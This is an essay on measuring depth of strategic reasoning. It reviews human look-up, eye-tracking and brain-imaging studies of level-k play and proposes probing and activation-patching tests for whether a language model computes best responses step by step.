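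Most of the players (71) had to look up their own and their partner's limits and targets, six numbers in all. A level-1 player needs only three of them, the partner's two limits and their own target. Someone who never looks up the partner's target therefore can't be working out the level-2 guess. Level-2 and level-3 players both need all six numbers, so only the order of their look-ups can distinguish them. A level-2 player should look up their own two limits in succession, because the partner's guess depends on them, while a level-3 player should look up the partner's two limits in succession.

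Costa-Gomes and Crawford used guesses and look-ups together to reliably classify 55 people: 29 at level 1, 14 at level 2, one at level 3, ten as equilibrium players and one who seemed to predict what the others actually guessed. The stricter analysis did not confirm level 3 for two of the three people whose guesses pointed to it.

Look-ups are limited evidence of how deeply someone reasons. Crawford notes that a person could memorise all the numbers before thinking, so we could not infer their reasoning from the order of their look-ups. People who open many boxes will also meet some requirements by accident. Someone can also collect everything a level-2 guess needs and then pick a number on a whim.

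Newer studies record eye movements instead of clicks. *Visual Attention and Strategic Sophistication in the Strategic Environment Effect* treats vertical eye movements in a payoff table as a sign that a person is comparing their own actions, and horizontal ones as a sign that they are forming a belief about the opponent. Eye tracking avoids the effort of clicking, but this interpretation depends on a similar assumption, that people look at numbers in the order they use them.

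### Brain activity in the guessing game

Brain imaging doesn't depend on where people look. *The Neural Basis of Bounded Rational Behavior* describes an experiment that Coricelli and Nagel published in 2009. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Groups of ten people played the guessing game for a prize of 10 euros a round, with various multipliers. In some rounds, each person played against the other nine. In others, each played against a computer they knew would pick nine numbers at random, so one step of reasoning was enough.

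Coricelli and Nagel sorted the players by their choices. Ten played at about level 1 against both people and the computer. Seven played at about level 1 against the computer but at level 2 or higher against people, and three played more or less at random.

The seven high-level players showed more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex when they faced people than when they faced the computer. This area, behind the middle of the forehead, is often active when people think about what others believe or want. In the low-level players, the extra activity was mainly in a neighbouring area, the rostral anterior cingulate cortex.

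Higher levels also require more arithmetic, so the researchers had people multiply a number by a factor once or twice outside the game. The second multiplication increased activity in parts of the parietal cortex, but neither task activated the medial prefrontal cortex. Medial prefrontal activity was also higher in people whose guesses were closer to the winning number, and that closeness was unrelated to skill at the multiplications. Arithmetic is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

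The experiment still doesn't measure the number of reasoning steps. It puts everyone at level 2 or above in one group of only seven people. The levels are also inferred from the players' choices, so the scans show which brain activity accompanies a high-level choice but can't independently confirm how the person reached it. High-level players might think more about the other people, or think about them differently, without nesting one belief inside another.

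The location of the activity can't settle this either. A map that Coricelli and Nagel reproduce from earlier research links the same general part of the brain to monitoring one's own actions, self-knowledge and tracking outcomes, as well as to thinking about other minds. In *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal in theory of mind*, areas associated with thinking about others became more active during rock-paper-scissors, although the experimenters had programmed the outcomes in advance. The players seem to have tried to model an opponent whose moves they couldn't predict. The control task differed from the game in other ways, which could explain part of the result.

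### Learning how an opponent will react

Other studies look for the quantities a player would have to calculate while learning about an opponent. Hampton (2007), in *Model-Based Decision Making in the Human Brain*, had pairs of people play about 100 rounds of an inspection game, in which an employee works or shirks and an employer inspects or doesn't. The employer earns 100 cents by not inspecting a worker and 25 cents by catching a shirker. The employee earns 50 cents by working when inspected or shirking when not. Hampton scanned one member of each of 16 pairs and discarded one pair for colluding, which left 15 scans.

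Hampton compared three accounts of how people play:

- In reinforcement learning, a player repeats whatever has paid well.
- In fictitious play, a player estimates the opponent's next action from the opponent's past actions and best-responds to it.
- In the influence model, a player also takes into account how the opponent will react to the player's own last action.

In the influence model, the employer updates the estimated probability p that the employee will work as follows:

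p′ = p + η(P − p) − κ p(1 − p)(Q − q)

P is 1 if the employee has just worked, and Q is 1 if the employer has just decided not to inspect. Otherwise, each is 0. The constants η and κ set the speed of learning. The remaining term, q, is a second-order belief, the employer's estimate of how likely the employee thought it was that there would be no inspection. If the employee expected an inspection and none came, Q − q is large, so the employer expects the employee to become less afraid of inspections and to work less.

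The influence model predicted people's choices best, but only by a small margin. Hampton fitted each model to the first 70 rounds and tested it on the last 30. The reported scores imply that the influence model typically gave a probability of 51.0% to the action a person chose, compared with 50.4% for fictitious play, 50.3% for reinforcement learning and 50% for a coin flip. People in this game have good reason to be unpredictable, so no model could do very well, but the brain results are still based on a model that explains only a small part of what people did.

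Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the expected reward calculated by the influence model more closely than the one calculated by reinforcement learning. Activity in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, tracked the last term in the formula, the correction for the player's influence. The journal version, *Neural correlates of mentalizing-related computations during strategic interactions in humans* (2008), reports the same roles for the two areas.

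One comparison is more convincing because the models make opposite predictions. The influence model predicts that players expect more reward when they switch actions than when they repeat one, especially in the employee's role, while the other two models predict that players expect less. In the employee's role, the medial prefrontal cortex was more active when people switched.

However, a player could reach similar expectations without a second-order belief. For example, an employer might just have noticed that the employee tends to work after an inspection. The influence model contains a term for what the employee expects, but a brain signal that correlates with the whole correction doesn't show that the brain calculates that term.

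In *Game Theory of Mind* (2008), Wako Yoshida and colleagues point out that a player who reasons to a limited depth has to estimate the other player's depth to respond well. They infer both depths from a sequence of choices in a stag hunt, a game in which players gain most by catching a large animal together but can catch a smaller one alone.

In a later imaging study, *Neural Mechanisms of Belief Inference during Cooperative Games*, people played a stag hunt with a computer partner whose depth of reasoning varied. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the side of the forehead, correlated with the depth of the person's own strategy, and activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex with their uncertainty about the partner's strategy.

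This comes closest to measuring depth of reasoning in a brain, but the signal could reflect effort, which rises with depth and with anything else that makes a game difficult. Coricelli and Nagel also found extra activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of their high-level players, which they linked to performance monitoring and cognitive control.

A larger study, *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought*, notes that earlier work used fairly small groups or people who knew they were playing a computer. It classified 195 pairs in a repeated trust game by their depth of reasoning and by how much they disliked unequal splits. Both matter because a person may return money to a partner out of fairness or because they expect the partner to send more next time.

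### Human measures and their network counterparts

Each human measure has a rough counterpart in a network:

| Human measure | Network counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Actions | A researcher can replay a network from exactly the same state |
| Payoff look-ups | Attention between tokens | A network receives the whole prompt and can look at many parts at once |
| Brain imaging | Probes | A probe has access to every number in the hidden state |
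| None in these studies | Activation patching | A researcher can replace one intermediate value and leave the rest alone |

A look-up is in one respect better evidence than attention. A number in a box that a person never opens can't have affected their guess, whereas information about a payoff may still reach the last token of a prompt through another token, even if the last token doesn't attend to the payoff directly. But a researcher can block attention to a payoff in the middle of a game and see whether the action changes, as You and colleagues did with paragraphs of a story.

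Imaging and probing both find correlations, but at very different resolutions. Hampton's scanner recorded one image every two seconds, with points 3 millimetres apart, so each measurement combined the activity of a great many neurons. A person may take several steps of reasoning between images. A researcher can read a network's hidden state after every layer, and so can ask whether one step comes before another.

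None of the human studies of strategic depth changed an intermediate step of someone's reasoning. The closest thing to an intervention on the brain is in a different part of Hampton's thesis, which studied two people with amygdala damage from a rare disease. While they learned which of two pictures paid better, their medial prefrontal cortex responded less to expected reward than other people's did. The damage resembles an ablation, but the researchers couldn't control or reverse it, and the task didn't involve an opponent.

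Experiments with people suggest a way to test the measures themselves. Besides the 88 players described above, Costa-Gomes and Crawford trained and paid 148 people to respond to a computer that followed a known rule, to see how people search when they reason in a particular way. A researcher could similarly train one small network to calculate repeated best responses and another to memorise the answers, then check whether a proposed test can distinguish them.

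### Why decoding "level 2" isn't enough

Decoding "level 2" from a language model's hidden state doesn't show that the model took two steps of reasoning. In the Ring 11–20 game, for example, players at levels 0 to 3 pick 20, 17, 14 and 11. Suppose a probe decodes "level 2" just before the model picks 14. The prompt may have described the opponent as a level-1 player, so that the model only had to add one to that label. The model may have learned from earlier examples of the game that level 2 goes with 14. Or it may have subtracted 3 from 20 twice without considering any payoffs.

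The probe may be detecting an action rather than a level of reasoning. In the game that Zhang and Sarkar designed, each level up to 9 has its own action, so a probe trained to detect level 2 can succeed by detecting the number 14. To tell which it detects, a researcher could change the starting point by telling the model that level-0 players pick 17. A level-2 player then picks 11, so a probe that detects the level should still read 2, while one that detects 14 should fail.

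Even a probe that passes this test could be reading a label. Evidence of two-step reasoning would have to show the result of the first step and that the second step depends on it.

### Studies of steps within a single pass

Some of the studies described earlier come close to testing for several steps of reasoning within one pass through a network. Jenner and colleagues found good evidence of a hidden step by patching Leela's follow-up move. But patching the opponent's reply, which comes between Leela's two moves, had no comparable effect, so the experiment doesn't show that Leela works out its follow-up by first working out the reply.

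You et al. tested nested beliefs more directly. They found that information about each character bypasses the other characters, which is some evidence against step-by-step nesting, at least when models have to answer directly.

The games of Sobotka and colleagues are closer to level-k reasoning because they involve payoffs and an opponent's strategy. In the three-hop version, probes identified the opponent poorly. Researchers could look in earlier layers for the two equilibrium strategies that the model has to derive and swap them if they find them. If the model uses these strategies, the swap should reverse its belief about which opponent it faces.

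### A proposed patching test

The Ring 11–20 game would allow a direct test of whether a network computes best responses one after another. If the prompt describes the opponents as level-2 players and the model has to answer at once, such a network should calculate 17, then 14, and then answer 11. Linear probes should find 17 in earlier layers than 14, and 14 in earlier layers than 11.

The researcher would then replace the stored 14 with 11. The best response to 11 is 18, which earns the smaller bonus for picking exactly 7 more than a neighbour. A model that calculates best responses should answer 18, while one that only subtracts 3 should answer 8.

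The replacement has to come from another run that doesn't itself lead to 18, or the patch might simply copy a finished answer. One solution is to use a version of the game in which level-0 players pick 17 and there is no smaller bonus. The sequence is then 17, 14, 11, 20, so the value at the second step is 11, as required, but the final answer is 20. If the patched model answers 18, that answer is correct in neither original run, much like the "beer" that Prakash and colleagues obtained by patching a story about coffee with one about tea.

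One rival explanation would remain: the model could have memorised the order 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, which would also take it from 11 to 18. The researcher can rule this out by changing the smaller bonus in the main run so that it rewards picking 8 more than a neighbour instead of 7. The sequence still begins 20, 17, 14, 11, but the best response to 11 is now 19, which earns 19 + 3 = 22. The table gives the answer each kind of model should produce after the patch.

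| How the model reaches its answer | Original bonus | Changed bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates the best response to the stored action | 18 | 19 |
| Recites the original sequence | 18 | 18 |
| Subtracts 3 from the stored action | 8 | 8 |
| Copies the finished answer from the other run | 20 | 20 |
| Looks up the answer for level 3 and ignores the stored action | 11 | 11 |

A longer chain would be a further check. With the original bonus and level-4 opponents, the model should calculate 17, 14, 11, 18 and 15. Replacing the 14 with 11 should change the remaining steps to 18, 15 and 12, so the final answer should fall from 15 to 12.

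A negative result would be harder to interpret. Apart from the usual possibilities of a second copy or the wrong layer, the model might have learned to combine steps. Starting from 20, two undercuts of 3 give the same result as one of 6, so a model could go straight to 14 without representing 17. If each best response takes at least one layer and depends on the previous one, the number of layers also limits how many a model can complete in a single pass.

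### From repeated steps to nested beliefs

A model could pass this test without representing what anyone believes. Because every player in the ring has the same payoffs, the model could apply one rule to one number repeatedly, just as a person can count down in the original 11–20 game.

The guessing games of Costa-Gomes and Crawford make this harder because the two players have different ranges and targets. In the game described above, a level-2 player starts from the second-order belief that the partner expects them to guess 400 on average, the middle of the player's own range. The player multiplies 400 by the partner's target to get 600, and then by their own target to get 420.

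In a network, a researcher could try changing these numbers one at a time. Changing the partner's expected guess from 600 to 700 should move the answer from 420 to 490. Changing the 400 to 450 should raise the partner's expected guess to 675 and the answer to 472.5. If the model instead multiplies the two targets first and then multiplies 400 by the result, 1.05, it will also answer 420, but probes shouldn't detect 600 anywhere.

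Even then, 400 might be just a number in a formula. To find out whether it stands for the partner's expectation, the researcher could make the same change while asking the model what the partner expects it to guess. If the answer also moves from 400 to 450, the model uses one stored value both to describe the partner's belief and to choose its own guess. A person's look-ups can show at most that the person had the information needed to form such a belief.

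### When the model writes out its steps

Written reasoning changes what the test measures. A model that writes "level 2 picks 14" can reread that number when it works out the next step, so it doesn't have to hold the whole chain in its hidden states or complete it in a single pass. Zhang and Sarkar let models reason before answering where the models supported it, so a correct answer at depth 9 doesn't show that a model can take nine steps internally. The models that You and colleagues tested did much better on deeply nested beliefs when they could reason first.

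When the model writes out its steps, the researcher can edit the text instead of the hidden state, by changing "14" to "11" and letting the model continue. If the model writes 18 next, it is calculating from the written number. If it returns to the original sequence, it may not have been using the text, or it may have detected the mistake and corrected it. The researcher would have to read the continuation to tell which.

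Zhang and Sarkar also compare the depth of reasoning that a model describes in its text with the depth that its action implies. If the action implies deeper reasoning than the text describes, the model may have either taken steps it didn't write down or remembered the answer. To distinguish these, a researcher would have to repeat the patching test on the hidden states at the token just before the model writes its action.
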